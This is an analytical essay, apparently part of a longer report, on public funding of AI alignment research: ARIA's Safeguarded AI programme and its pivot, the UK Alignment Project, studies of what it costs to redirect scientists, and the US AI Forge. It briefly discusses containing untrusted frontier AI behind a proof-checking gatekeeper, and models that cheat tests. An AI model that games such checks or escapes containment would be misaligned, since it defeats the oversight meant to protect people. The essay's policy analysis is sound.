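The government set up the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2023, partly in imitation of ARPA. ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, whose first director, the software engineer David Dalrymple, set out his thesis in early 2024. Dalrymple chose the problem and much of the method, then looked for teams to develop the parts, whereas ARPA's managers in the 1960s picked laboratories they trusted and mostly let them choose the problems.

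His idea was to get useful work from a powerful AI system without having to trust it. In its call for applicants, ARIA described a secure facility that would keep frontier AI contained and use it to make narrower tools, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety for its particular job. For a tool that balances supply and demand on an electricity grid, the guarantee would need:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the grid behaves, including what its operators are unsure about;
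- a formal specification of acceptable outcomes, for example that the tool may raise the chance of a blackout by no more than a stated amount compared with doing nothing;
- a proof certificate, which is an argument a computer can check that the tool meets the specification in every situation the model allows.

The scheme works only if checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. One example of a certificate is a Lyapunov function, which gives every state x of a system a number V(x). The number is zero at the operators' target state and positive everywhere else, and it falls at each step, so that V(x<sub>t+1</sub>) < V(x<sub>t</sub>). Under mild conditions, a system with such a function settles into the target state. Finding a suitable V for a neural network that runs a grid may be very hard, but an AI system can do the searching. A small, trusted program then only has to confirm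 that V has these properties. The AI's honesty doesn't matter at this step, because a false certificate fails the check.

However, the check proves only that the tool meets the specification inside the model. If the model leaves out a kind of storm, or the specification leaves out a kind of harm, the grid can still fail despite a flawless proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann accepts that people will have to audit specifications and assumptions carefully, because trust in the tool depends on them.

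Dalrymple also hoped that working examples would persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through such a checker, which he called a gatekeeper. ARIA divided the work into theory and tools, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. For the machine learning part, it planned to pay up to five teams to write proposals over three and a half months, then give one non-profit £18 million.

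### What ARIA changed

ARIA abandoned the £18 million award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explains the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so he thought companies would soon produce most of the abilities he needed without his help. He told colleagues that he would probably reject every team. ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, Dalrymple agreed, and the chief executive approved the decision.

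That money went to theory and tools instead. ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applications work, for a reason that weakens the original thesis more. Dalrymple had assumed that companies might not make the most dangerous AI openly available, in which case a contained system with a gatekeeper would have been a good way to use it. ARIA accepts in *Safeguarded AI* that events have falsified this assumption.

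Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director in 2026, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In her revised thesis of May 2026, she adds that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with software that resists cyberattacks. It is due to end in late 2027.

The forecast behind the first change looks right. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line biology program, which would have taken a human engineer two to 17 weeks. A non-profit that started work in 2026 with £18 million would probably have spent it on abilities that companies were about to sell. Anyone who funds alignment on a short timeline runs this risk, which Bush's contractors hardly faced because no company was about to sell a better radar.

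The ARPA model also made it easy to stop. The Virus Cancer Program went on for years after Zinder's committee criticised it, while ARIA needed only a few conversations to cancel its competition. Some of the harm fell on the teams that had been preparing bids. The same handful of people wrote the plan, decided it was out of date and chose the replacement, which is less reassuring. A director who has spent years on an idea may not be the best person to notice when to give it up. Dalrymple says it hadn't occurred to him that he could cancel the competition so late until a colleague suggested it.

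### How well the design suits alignment

Company ownership of the models is not much of an obstacle for Safeguarded AI. Checking a certificate doesn't require the weights of the model that found it, so ordinary paid access is enough. Dalrymple saw the companies as likely users of the tools, which ARIA will release as open source. Developers could train a model to write programs that come with proofs. A proof checker is harder for a model to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

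The programme also starts from more settled science than most alignment research does. Mathematicians agree about what counts as a proof, which gives ARIA something close to the decisive tests that OSRD had. ARIA has a good precedent in HACMS, a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, who now runs ARIA. In the last decade, HACMS put formally verified software on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood long attempts by experts to break in. But writing proofs took far more work as systems got larger, and ARIA is betting that AI can now do most of that work.

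ARIA has this advantage partly because of the problems it chose. A firewall's designers can write down fairly completely what it should do, but nobody knows how to write a specification for an AI system that advises millions of people or runs a company. Ammann lists gathering and combining people's views on acceptable risk as an open challenge. She also says that how much AI agents can help ARIA depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and she doesn't assume that frontier models will remain steerable through 2030.

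A verified firewall protects a power station from other people's AI systems but doesn't change what those systems pursue, so it isn't alignment research. ARIA may well be right that this is the better use of its money now. But an excellent firewall in 2027 would be very weak evidence for the gatekeeper idea, and it shouldn't count as a success for a directed programme in alignment. Short timelines pushed ARIA towards work that produces results quickly, and much of that work lies outside alignment.

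The £59 million of public money gave mathematicians and computer scientists funding that didn't depend on a dominant funder like Coefficient Giving or on the price of AI shares. But the funding is temporary. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* already listed several of the theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on a learning theory for AI safety, which was closer to alignment than most of the others.

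The results so far are modest. One team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. Other teams have worked on the theory, and ARIA wants that work to produce a single dissertation-length definition of its modelling languages. Applications for the main cybersecurity competition closed in July 2026, but in early December ARIA still hadn't named the winners. It had opened another call, in which teams will work in eight-week cycles and a separate group will attack each system they claim to have verified. Those attacks should produce the first real evidence about whether the new plan works.

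### The Alignment Project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. Its first partners included Canadian and British research bodies, ARIA, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI, Microsoft and an Australian government department were among the partners that joined in February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million was about a fifth of the total.

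AISI offered £50,000 to £1 million per project. Researchers could also get credits for querying AI models, advice from AISI's alignment team, and a share of up to £5 million in cloud computing from AWS, according to CIFAR, the Canadian research institute. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* adds that Anthropic would provide computing and that venture capital funds would invest in commercial products.

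AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It invited 101 full proposals, sent them to expert reviewers and a moderation board, and funded 60. If the whole £27 million went to those projects, the average grant was £450,000.

The 60 projects come from fields including mathematics, economics and cognitive science. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI, including what a system should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

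The Alignment Project's scattered portfolio is a sensible way to fund a field that hasn't agreed on its methods. AISI can back several incompatible ideas, whereas ARIA's teams all have to contribute to one toolkit. The programme can succeed even if most of its 60 projects fail. But nobody in it is responsible for turning a good theorem into something a company can use.

OpenAI is helping to pay for research that might embarrass it, which is a natural cause for concern. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that OpenAI said its money would not influence the choice of projects. This is fairly believable because AISI runs the selection and OpenAI supplies a minority of the funds. An applicant who hopes to work at OpenAI may still avoid certain topics, and no selection process can prevent that.

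The computing offer only partly solves the problem of companies owning the models, because credits don't give anyone access to the internals of Claude or GPT. This may matter little to the theorists who won many of the grants, but it matters more to anyone who wants to test whether a theory holds for the models that companies deploy.

### What it costs to move a scientist

AISI is betting that a grant of this size will get good people to work on something new. *The Elasticity of Science*, by the economist Kyle Myers (2020), estimates how much money it takes to get medical researchers to change direction. It draws on how scientists responded when NIH set aside $2 million to $3 million for research on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invited them to compete for it.

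Myers combined the money on offer in each competition, how similar the topic was to each scientist's earlier publications, and whether the scientist applied. Suppose a biologist is equally likely to apply for $2 million to study something close to her usual subject and $3 million to study something further away, with the same chance of winning either. The extra $1 million must be about enough to compensate her for the larger change of subject. Myers's statistical model makes this comparison for many scientists at once and accounts for how each one's chances depend on who else enters.

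Myers (2019), in *Scientist-led or mission-oriented*, estimates that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million before changing research direction by 30%, a size of change that is common in the data. None of NIH's usual grants is that large. The American Economic Association notes in its summary that similarity to past work influenced who applied much more than money did.

Myers also checked whether the grants changed what the winners did by comparing scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the target topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. Still, the scientists who pursued these grants seem to have been more productive, perhaps by enough to more than cover the extra cost of targeted funding.

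At the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's gift, the Alignment Project's average grant is worth about $600,000, less than a sixth of Myers's $4 million estimate. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because biomedical laboratories are expensive. Taken at face value, though, the estimate implies that AISI's grants will redirect researchers only a little.

### Would alignment be cheaper?

The cost of redirecting researchers depends on whom the funder wants to move. A biologist who dislikes one of NIH's targeted calls can apply for an ordinary grant, and some of Myers's $4 million presumably reflects the value of that alternative. Existing alignment researchers have few other places to go if a large funder changes its priorities, so they should be much cheaper to redirect than biologists, at least if they aren't tempted by a job at an AI company. A dominant alignment funder therefore has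 more influence over researchers than NIH has over its scientists, and more reason to use that influence carefully.

The shortage of funders has the opposite effect on outsiders. A tenured economist has a reputation and funding in economics. If she moves to alignment and the only interested funder loses interest, she has spent several years on work that her old colleagues may not value. She should ask for more to take that risk, or refuse to move far from economics.

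Other features of a young field make it easier to enter. A newcomer has less to learn before reaching the unsolved problems, a mathematician doesn't need a new laboratory, and some people will switch fields for less money because they are frightened of AI. The 800 applications suggest that AISI had no trouble attracting interest with the funding it offered.

However, the number of applications doesn't show how far the applicants were willing to move from their existing research. Silverstein had already helped to develop the training method that she and Ganguli are now testing, and Bergemann and Morris are using the kind of economics they are known for. In Myers's terms, these may be small changes. The fund could be getting excellent value, since it gains decades of expertise and pays only for a new application of it. It could also be paying people to describe what they were doing anyway as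 alignment. The fund could learn a lot about which is the case by checking, in 2030, how many of the 60 groups are still working on alignment without its money.

Newcomers may also have to win over their new colleagues. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about studies that collect data directly from people. Technical researchers tended to value such studies less and to collaborate less across disciplines. A cognitive scientist who moves into the field might find it easier to get a grant than to get technical colleagues to consider the work.

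A first project in alignment therefore probably costs less than Myers's figure suggests, while getting an established outsider to move permanently may cost more. Which one a funder needs depends on how soon dangerous AI arrives. If it is six years away, an effect that fades after four or five years lasts for most of that time. If it is 24 years away, the funder would have to keep renewing its grants or make sure that somebody else did.

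### After the first round

UK AISI had promised to open a second round of *The Alignment Project* in the summer of 2026. By August, the project's website listed applications as closed and a similar programme as unlikely that year, although the institute expected to run other academic grants.

Around the same time, several people behind the fund left to start Resolution, a non-profit led by Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist. Their departure may have left the fund unable to run a second round, but that is a guess. Coefficient Giving promised Resolution $108 million, plus $52 million if it hires well and needs the computing. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the grant took six weeks from the first conversation and that Coefficient will be its only funder at first. The Alignment Project took nearly seven months from launch to awards and gave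 out less than a quarter as much.

The Alignment Project, the best example of a public alternative to Coefficient, lost senior staff to an organisation that relies entirely on Coefficient. Having 16 partners made the project less vulnerable to any one of them leaving, but it still depended on a few people at AISI. In autumn 2026, the fund was no more useful to a researcher with a new idea than if it had lost its money.

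The founders of Resolution make a serious argument against small, scattered grants. If groups working on different ideas share their results only every six months, and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have very few chances to learn from one another. The founders want 40 to 80 staff within two years, working on several ideas at once, because they don't think any single approach is very likely to succeed. A large organisation can also afford the security that companies may demand before they share unreleased models. People who work together may start to think alike, so Resolution's plan is to give each research director a good deal of autonomy, much as Coefficient could reduce conformity by delegating its decisions.

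Irving and his colleagues also considered joining an AI company, which would have solved the problem of access. One reason they gave for staying out was that they "might need to yell". They think most safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few ideas, nearly all of them experimental.

It is far too early to judge the Alignment Project's grants. AISI awarded them in February 2026, and a mathematician who started that spring might reasonably have nothing to publish yet. The fund has shown that a government can attract hundreds of applicants from outside the field and choose among them in well under a year, but not that they can make progress on alignment.

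### The American plan

A week before the Alignment Project began, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan recommended that DARPA lead a programme on interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), control (keeping a model that may be misaligned from doing damage) and robustness against deliberate attacks. DARPA would work with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

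DARPA and NSF announced AI Forge in June 2026, a little over ten months after it was recommended. They also published a report on research challenges and a request for information, through which universities can submit ideas but receive no funding. *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026) puts the planned awards at $750,000 to $3 million per project, but this figure needs confirmation because it comes from a blog post for a company that sells help with grant applications. There is no good public evidence yet of a total budget or of any grants.

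DARPA (2026) describes AI Forge as foundational research on needs unique to national security, meant to complement commercial work and give frontier companies a way to invest in the same questions. The armed forces could be the committed user that alignment lacks, since they want AI systems they can rely on and could refuse to buy others. But they may have little interest in problems that don't affect their own systems. They may also withdraw support from research without a clear military use, as ARPA did with some of its AI laboratories' work in the 1970s.
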